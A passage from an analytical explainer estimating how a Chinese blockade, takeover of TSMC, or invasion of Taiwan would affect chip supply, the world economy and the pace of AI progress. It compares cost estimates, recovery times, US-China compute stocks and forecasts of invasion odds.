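| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Over $2 trillion | Sales, trade and investment at risk |
| IEP | Blockade | $2.7 trillion | Lost output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | About $5 trillion | Lost output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics and IEP | War | About $10 trillion | Lost output |
| Chip industry report | Loss of Taiwan's chips | 11% of American output | Lost national output |

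Rhodium's total is not directly comparable with the others. About $1.6 trillion of it is revenue that companies could lose without Taiwanese chips. A carmaker's revenue includes the value of parts it buys from suppliers, so adding up revenues can count the same production more than once. But Rhodium also left out sanctions and the wider effects of a financial crisis, which could make the loss much larger.

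The two estimates of output lost in a blockade differ mainly in how far the damage spreads. IEP expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by nearly 40% and China's by 7%. These two economies account for $1.6 trillion of the loss, and output in other countries falls by about 1.4% on average. Bloomberg expected Taiwan to lose only 12% of its output but assumed much more harm elsewhere, including a 3% fall in American output.

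The totals also depend on how long the blockade lasts and how quickly companies find other chips. Several of the estimates predate the AI spending of 2025 and 2026, so they probably understate what a chip shortage would cost today.

### The effect on AI investment

AI companies would at first have more money than they could spend, because much of their investment goes to hardware that they couldn't buy during a blockade. Owners of existing chips could charge higher rents, which would protect some of them from the recession.

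Lack of money would do more damage during the recovery. A deep recession would reduce the advertising and cloud revenue that pays for much AI investment, and lower share prices would make it harder to raise capital. Developers might also stop building data centres for which they had no chips, and then lack sites when deliveries resumed.

Suppose that in the year after a six-month halt, companies could afford only half the chips they would normally have bought. Their stock would grow from 60 million to 120 million H100-equivalents instead of 180 million, adding more than four months to the delay. Governments would probably subsidise new fabs after such a crisis, but those would take years to open.

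### Taking over TSMC without an invasion

China might try to gain control of Taiwan's chips while keeping the fabs open. In *Silicon Hegemon*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, Collins and Erickson (2023) describe how China could combine military pressure with an offer to buy TSMC. They consider this unlikely but think the consequences would be serious enough to prepare for.

In their scenario, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. It requires aircraft to land at a Chinese airport before continuing to Taiwan, and ships to stop for inspection. Most air cargo services stop flying, and food and fuel begin to run low. President Xi Jinping assures TSMC's customers and suppliers that their shipments are safe.

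By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion at the lower price. China will protect traffic to the island if TSMC and Taiwan's government accept, but the exercises may continue if they refuse.

Unlike a blockade, a successful takeover could leave TSMC making as many chips as before, but China could decide who received them. It might reward companies whose governments cooperated, supply its own AI developers first and stop TSMC from expanding in Arizona. Existing American export controls would then do little to limit China's access to advanced chips.

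Such a deal would face several obstacles. TSMC's chairman doesn't own a controlling stake, so could not sell one. Americans held 41% of the company's Taiwan-listed shares when Collins and Erickson wrote, and the United States could try to invalidate a forced sale. Taiwan's government could also block it, as it did in 2015 when a Chinese state-backed company tried to buy stakes in three Taiwanese chip firms.

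Even a completed purchase might not give China working fabs. Engineers could leave or work badly on purpose, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could withhold software, materials and machines. But this would also stop chips from reaching their own companies, and Collins and Erickson doubt that every ally would accept that. If the three countries did cut TSMC off, AI companies would face much the same shortage as in a blockade.

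Collins and Erickson propose giving Taiwan's government a "golden share", which would let it veto any change of control. They also suggest giving employees shares that would become void if China took over. Both measures would make a purchase harder, but neither would protect the island's ships and planes.

### The silicon shield

According to the "silicon shield" argument, Taiwan's chips deter an attack because China would damage its own economy by stopping production and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

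The economic estimates support the first part. A 7% fall in output would be a disaster for China, which buys more than half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, calls the fabs a "hollow prize". Capturing them would not prevent the loss, because they need foreign machines, materials and software.

However, China has wanted to control Taiwan since long before the island made advanced chips. CFR's *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that chip dependence makes an attack more expensive but would not stop one if China thought it was losing Taiwan for good. A formal declaration of independence, for example, would almost certainly lead to an attack whatever the economic cost. Chip dependence could still help deter an attack in a less urgent dispute, when China would lose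 little by waiting.

The second part of the argument depends on what the United States is willing to risk. Defense Priorities argues that a war with China would do far more harm than any chip shortage, so protecting the chip supply can't justify one. It also warns that military efforts to deter China could persuade it to act before Taiwan's defences improve. Supporters of deterrence would answer that a visibly weak defence could also tempt China to act.

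AI may be making China's reliance on Taiwanese chips less of a deterrent to a blockade. If Chinese companies stop using Taiwanese foundries while American companies depend on them more, a blockade would do relatively more harm to the United States. China might then see slowing American AI as an advantage of a blockade. It would still suffer from the wider recession and lose Taiwanese chips that its other industries need.

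The shield would also offer little protection against a quarantine that let chips through. China could promise to keep TSMC's exports moving, as it does in Collins and Erickson's scenario, and avoid much of the economic damage that is supposed to deter it. TSMC's customers would then have a reason to ask their governments not to break the quarantine.

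## A war that stops or destroys Taiwan's chip factories

A blockade would leave Taiwan's chip factories intact, but an invasion could put them out of use for years. The rest of the world would probably need five or six years to bring AI chip production back to its 2026 level. Over the first five years, the world's AI computing power would grow by less than it now grows in a single year. In May 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 18%.

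### Why the fabs might not work after an invasion

A chip factory can stop production without being hit directly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast of human-level AI, lists 13 ways in which an invasion or the threat of one could cut TSMC's supply to AI companies. They include accidental damage, sabotage by either side, engineers refusing to work, and shortages of materials.

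Fighting could also cut off the power. Gelsinger's figure of 90 days to restart a fab assumes its staff and suppliers would still be available, but under occupation they might not be. Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, said an invasion would "render TSMC factory not operable" because the fabs depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Liu had an interest in discouraging an attack, but TSMC does depend on these suppliers.

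Skilled staff may be the hardest part to replace. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, write that advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that a fab needs expertise that is hard to copy to reach a profitable yield. Chinese engineers who took over an undamaged fab might therefore get it running but have to throw away most of the chips.

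Taiwan or its allies could try to evacuate the most important engineers. Yadav and Reason think this is unlikely, because the organisers would have to work out quickly who was irreplaceable and then rely on those people to return if needed.

Yadav and Reason also doubt that other countries would keep up sanctions for long, because sanctions would hurt those countries' own economies. If they are right, China might eventually obtain the parts and servicing it needed. Vision of Humanity, by contrast, expects sanctions and an exodus of talent to cause China major difficulties even if it captured the fabs intact.

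Some analysts have proposed that Taiwan threaten to disable its own fabs, either to deter an invasion or to stop China from using them. Yadav and Reason consider this a weak deterrent because China cares more about controlling Taiwan than about its chips. Carrying out the threat could also damage Taiwanese morale and give the United States less reason to fight. The semiconductor analyst Claus Aasholm, quoted by Tom's Hardware, asks whether China might plan to destroy the fabs itself, in which case the threat would not deter an invasion.

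### How long recovery would take

Estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to 20 years, mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 20 months | Time for other companies to catch up with TSMC |
| 3 years | Time without new iPhones after one well-placed missile strike |
| 3 to 5 years | Time to build one fab |
| 15 years | Time for which world microprocessor output would stay at early-2000s levels |
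| At least 20 years | Time for the United States to become independent of Taiwan and China for chips |

Tom's Hardware reports the 3-year and 20-year figures, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the construction time for a fab. The other two figures appear in Baram Sosis's *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post from around the start of 2026. Sosis takes the 20 months from an earlier report but doesn't explain what "catch up" means.

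Twenty months is plausible if it refers to the quality of the manufacturing process. A common reply from people who think losing TSMC would matter less is that Samsung is only about one generation behind and Intel about two. According to Yadav and Reason, TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits about 315 million transistors into a square millimetre and its 5-nanometre about 185 million. A chip made one generation behind would therefore fit about 40% fewer transistors into the same area, a modest loss compared with having no new chips.

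The reply is much weaker on quantity. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make chips below 10 nanometres on a commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution (2023). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that company leaders consistently name AI chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on new compute. Samsung and Intel therefore have few idle production lines to offer. The generation labels are also partly marketing and don't show how many working chips a company gets from each wafer.

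AI companies could free some capacity by outbidding makers of phones and computers. *Transformative AGI* predicted that they would struggle to outbid Apple, but TSMC now earns three times as much from high-performance computing as from smartphones. The first chips redesigned for Samsung's or Intel's factories might arrive within twenty months, but the two companies would not be able to replace Taiwan's output in that time.

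The 15-year figure comes from a 2022 newsletter about a podcast discussion of the loss of Taiwan's chip industry. It is based on the assumptions that replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars and that the world would need many years to build the fabs and tools and relearn the engineering. One of the podcast's guests also warned that new fabs might not reach good yields without Taiwanese engineers.

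This estimate looks too pessimistic for chips in general. According to Vision of Humanity, Taiwan recently made 20% of the world's semiconductors and 37% of its logic chips, so most factories are elsewhere. Output could fall to early-2000s levels only if a lack of Taiwanese parts also shut down many of those factories and nobody found substitutes for years. One reader replied to Sosis that the estimate also predates TSMC's production in Arizona.

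The earlier estimate of production without Taiwan is a better starting point for AI chips. Under that estimate, output would be 5% to 10% of the 2026 level in the first year and 15% to 30% in the third. If output then doubled every year as new fabs and packaging plants opened, it would pass the 2026 level in the fifth or sixth year.

By the end of the fifth year, the world's stock of AI chips would have grown from 60 million H100-equivalents to between 108 million and 155 million. At the recent rate of growth, the same increase would take six to ten months. Under the conversion rule used earlier, AI progress would therefore be a little over four years behind its previous trend. The delay would still be close to four years even if the stock would otherwise have only doubled each year.

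Several things could change this result. Old chips would wear out over five years, worsening the shortage. The shortage would matter less if an AI could improve itself without more compute. The estimate also assumes that South Korea's factories keep running. Tom's Hardware reports that an invasion could put Korean chipmakers out of action too, and without their high-bandwidth memory, even processors made in Arizona would be of little use for AI.

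### Whether the United States or China would lose more

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing competition over advanced AI, argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than China's and could give China a decisive advantage. Sosis is less sure, because China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan. During a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and act against smuggling.

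If their shares of world compute were the same as in 2025, the United States would have about 45 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 8.4 million. The next table assumes that over three years the United States obtains another 10 million from factories outside Taiwan, including Intel's and those in Arizona, and that China gets only the chips it can make itself. There is no reliable figure for China's wartime output, so the table shows results for four possible levels.

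| China's yearly output (millions) | China's stock after three years (millions) | American stock after three years (millions) | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 55 | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 17 | 55 | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 38 | 55 | 1.4 times |
| 16 | 56 | 55 | None |

The United States starts with 5.4 times as much AI computing power as China. To catch up in three years, China would have to make about 16 million H100-equivalents a year, or 40% of what the world added in 2026. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Chinese AI chips still lagged in performance and were hard to produce at scale without advanced lithography machines. The chips already installed in American data centres would therefore probably keep the United States ahead for several years.

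*Superintelligence Strategy* is still right that the United States would lose more growth than China. Ten million chips would give the United States only about two months' worth of normal growth in three years, leaving it 34 months behind its own trend. If China made 3 million chips a year and would otherwise have tripled its stock annually, it would be about 28 months behind its own trend.

Sosis points out that China might also try to disable American fabs, for example with cyberattacks, and that the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. If neither country could make chips, the larger American stock would become even more valuable, unless someone attacked the data centres too.

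Money could also run short. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would shrink China's economy by 11% and America's by 6.6% in the first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum discussion, describes a scenario in which China wins Taiwan, the American AI boom collapses and Chinese AI takes the lead by 2030. A crash would bankrupt some AI companies but would not destroy their chips, which a richer company or the government could buy. The crash would do more lasting harm if nobody could afford to build replacement fabs.

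China would gain most if it captured working fabs and kept their engineers. Sosis considers this unlikely but worries that the United States might loosen its export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC and ASML, in a settlement to end a war or blockade. American leaders who didn't expect AI to become very powerful might see this as a minor concession.

### The odds of an invasion

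The best-funded near-term forecast is Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* (2026), where traders had staked $23.4 million by mid-May and gave an invasion a 7% chance. Polymarket's longer-running question, *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* (2026), had attracted only about $574,000. Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* uses play money and a strict definition that excludes blockades and isolated incidents.

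| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | May 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 7% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Large-scale invasion before 2027 | 7% |
| Polymarket | May 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 18% |
| Manifold, cited by Sosis | Around January 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
| Manifold, cited by Sosis | Around January 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |
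| Metaculus | May 2023 | Invasion by 2035 | 40% |
| Six superforecasters | July 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% |

The Metaculus and superforecaster figures come from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Their five-year period ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, as a 14% forecast would lead us to expect.

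The Polymarket odds from May imply about a 12% chance of an invasion in 2027, given that less than a month of 2026 is left and none has happened. The true chance could be lower. *Transformative AGI* notes that interest rates can distort long-term markets by up to about five percentage points a year, because traders must tie up their money to correct a wrong price. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China was unlikely to attempt an invasion by 2027, and Continuum Economics put the chance of a blockade or invasion in 2027 or 2028 at 5% to 10%.

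Surveys of experts are harder to turn into odds. In a March 2022 poll of international relations scholars, 7% expected China to use military force against Taiwan within a year and 71% did not. *Transformative AGI* combines this with two similar polls, treats the share of experts who answered yes as a yearly risk of about 8%, and gets a 71% risk over 15 years. But the share of experts who expect an attack can differ from the probability that experts assign to one. Some of those who answered no may have thought the risk was 20%, and others that it was close to zero.

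### Whether AI forecasts leave war out

Sosis argues that a war over Taiwan may come before AI transforms the world economy, for reasons unrelated to AI. China has been building up its armed forces for years, and Xi, who was 72 when Sosis wrote, may want to take the island in his lifetime. Most AI forecasts either ignore this possibility or assume that any conflict with China would be about AI.

In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has more compute. In another scenario that Sosis discusses, China blockades the island as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also makes overall forecasts that are supposed to account for everything, but it doesn't mention a war in them.

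How much the omission matters depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. The table gives the chance that an invasion comes first. The yearly risk of 3% is close to the superforecasters' estimate, and 11% matches Manifold's odds for the years before 2030.

| Time until transformative AI | Chance of an earlier invasion at 3% a year | Chance at 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | 21% |
| 5 years | 14% | 44% |
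| 10 years | 26% | 69% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that Sosis had made the group's expected dates sound later than they were. Sosis then changed the post to say that only some of the forecasters had median dates in the 2030s for AI far more capable than humans. The speed of AI progress since then gives the two-year row more weight and makes it less likely that a war would come first.

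Even a substantial risk of war may change an average forecast only slightly. If there is a 14% chance that an invasion happens before the AI breakthrough and delays the breakthrough by four years, the average expected date moves back about seven months. At 44%, it moves back 21 months. These estimates are probably too high, because if the invasion came shortly before the breakthrough, companies would already have installed most of the chips they needed. But a forecaster who ignores war will seriously underestimate the chance of the breakthrough coming very late.

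*Transformative AGI* is one of the few forecasts to include war explicitly. It puts the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% and assumes such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying transformative AI past that year, which gives a 30% chance of a delay caused by war. These are personal judgements by people who say they aren't experts on war, but readers can substitute their own.

The newer forecasts have mostly treated war separately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that chip production will support current growth in the largest training runs until 2030, by which time they could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. This projection assumes continued investment, so it does not apply if Taiwan's fabs are lost. Whitfill and colleagues modelled slower growth in compute, but they based the slowdown on OpenAI's spending plans.

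Sosis's *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* adds an invasion to a simple version of the *AI 2027* model. Sosis chose many of the numbers by hand, so the model is more useful for exploring how a war might affect the AI race than for predicting dates. Sosis wants people with more expertise to build better models of AI progress during a war.

### Whether the AI race could cause a war

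China might also attack because of AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have weakened the silicon shield, since China has less reason to protect fabs whose best chips it can't buy. America's lead in AI depends on those same chips. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might see an attack as a way to both take Taiwan and slow American AI.

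The incentive would be greatest in the next few years, because the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to attack. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons for doubt. China sees Taiwan's status mainly as a political question, its own economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised questions about its armed forces. Chinese leaders may think that American companies exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI. China has focused more on using AI in industry and robotics.

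An attack would also be a poor way for China to catch up. The United States could still have three times as much compute as China after three years without Taiwan's fabs (see the earlier table). It would have even more compute if China attacked later, because American companies are installing chips so quickly. And if AI were close to improving itself, the chips already in the United States might be enough to reach that point. An attack makes more sense if China has its own chip industry and expects a long competition than if it fears an American breakthrough within months.

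*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of compute, and its forces seized TSMC's factories. The seizure set American companies back significantly and sometimes helped China, if it could restart production. But the players had come to a game about AI, so they probably gave chips more importance than real leaders would.

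AI could also make the United States more willing to fight. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's huge investment in Arizona could help draw the country into a war over Taiwan. Like Defense Priorities, Goldstein thinks chips can't justify such a war. If the United States did fight, fabs and data centres in other countries would be at risk too.

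### Whether a wartime slowdown would make AI safer

A war could cut the supply of new compute more than any law proposed so far, and a delay of several years would give researchers more time to learn how to control powerful AI. But they would have to work in much worse conditions, and the war could kill a great many people.

Governments at war would probably treat AI as a weapon. Sosis expects secret state projects, attacks on fabs and data centres, and even assassinations if leaders began to take advanced AI seriously during the fighting. Safety researchers could then find it hard to publish their results or inspect other developers' systems. The United States and China would also be unlikely to agree on limits or let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

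The most advanced projects might not slow down at first. In *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, the American companies merge after the invasion, and the leading project's compute rises 2.5-fold overnight, equal to about ten months of progress at the recent growth rate. A government could do something similar by taking over chips that now serve ordinary customers. The shortage would therefore affect the public first, while a military project with few outside checks kept growing.

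A war could also remove the lead that gives AI developers time to be cautious. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading American project slows down to fix a dangerous system because it is far enough ahead of China to do so. In the forum model, the American lead shrinks to three months if China steals an important AI system and an invasion follows in March 2026. That date has passed and the exact number means little, but two hostile countries with similar capabilities would both be afraid to pause.

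Military spending might even speed AI up, if the extra research outweighed the loss of chips. Traders on the Manifold question *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* put the chance at 18% in December 2025, although only about 15 people had taken part. They are probably right to expect a delay, because money can't quickly replace the fabs. But governments could spend it on engineers, electricity and better algorithms for the chips they already had, and they wouldn't have to spend much of it on safety.
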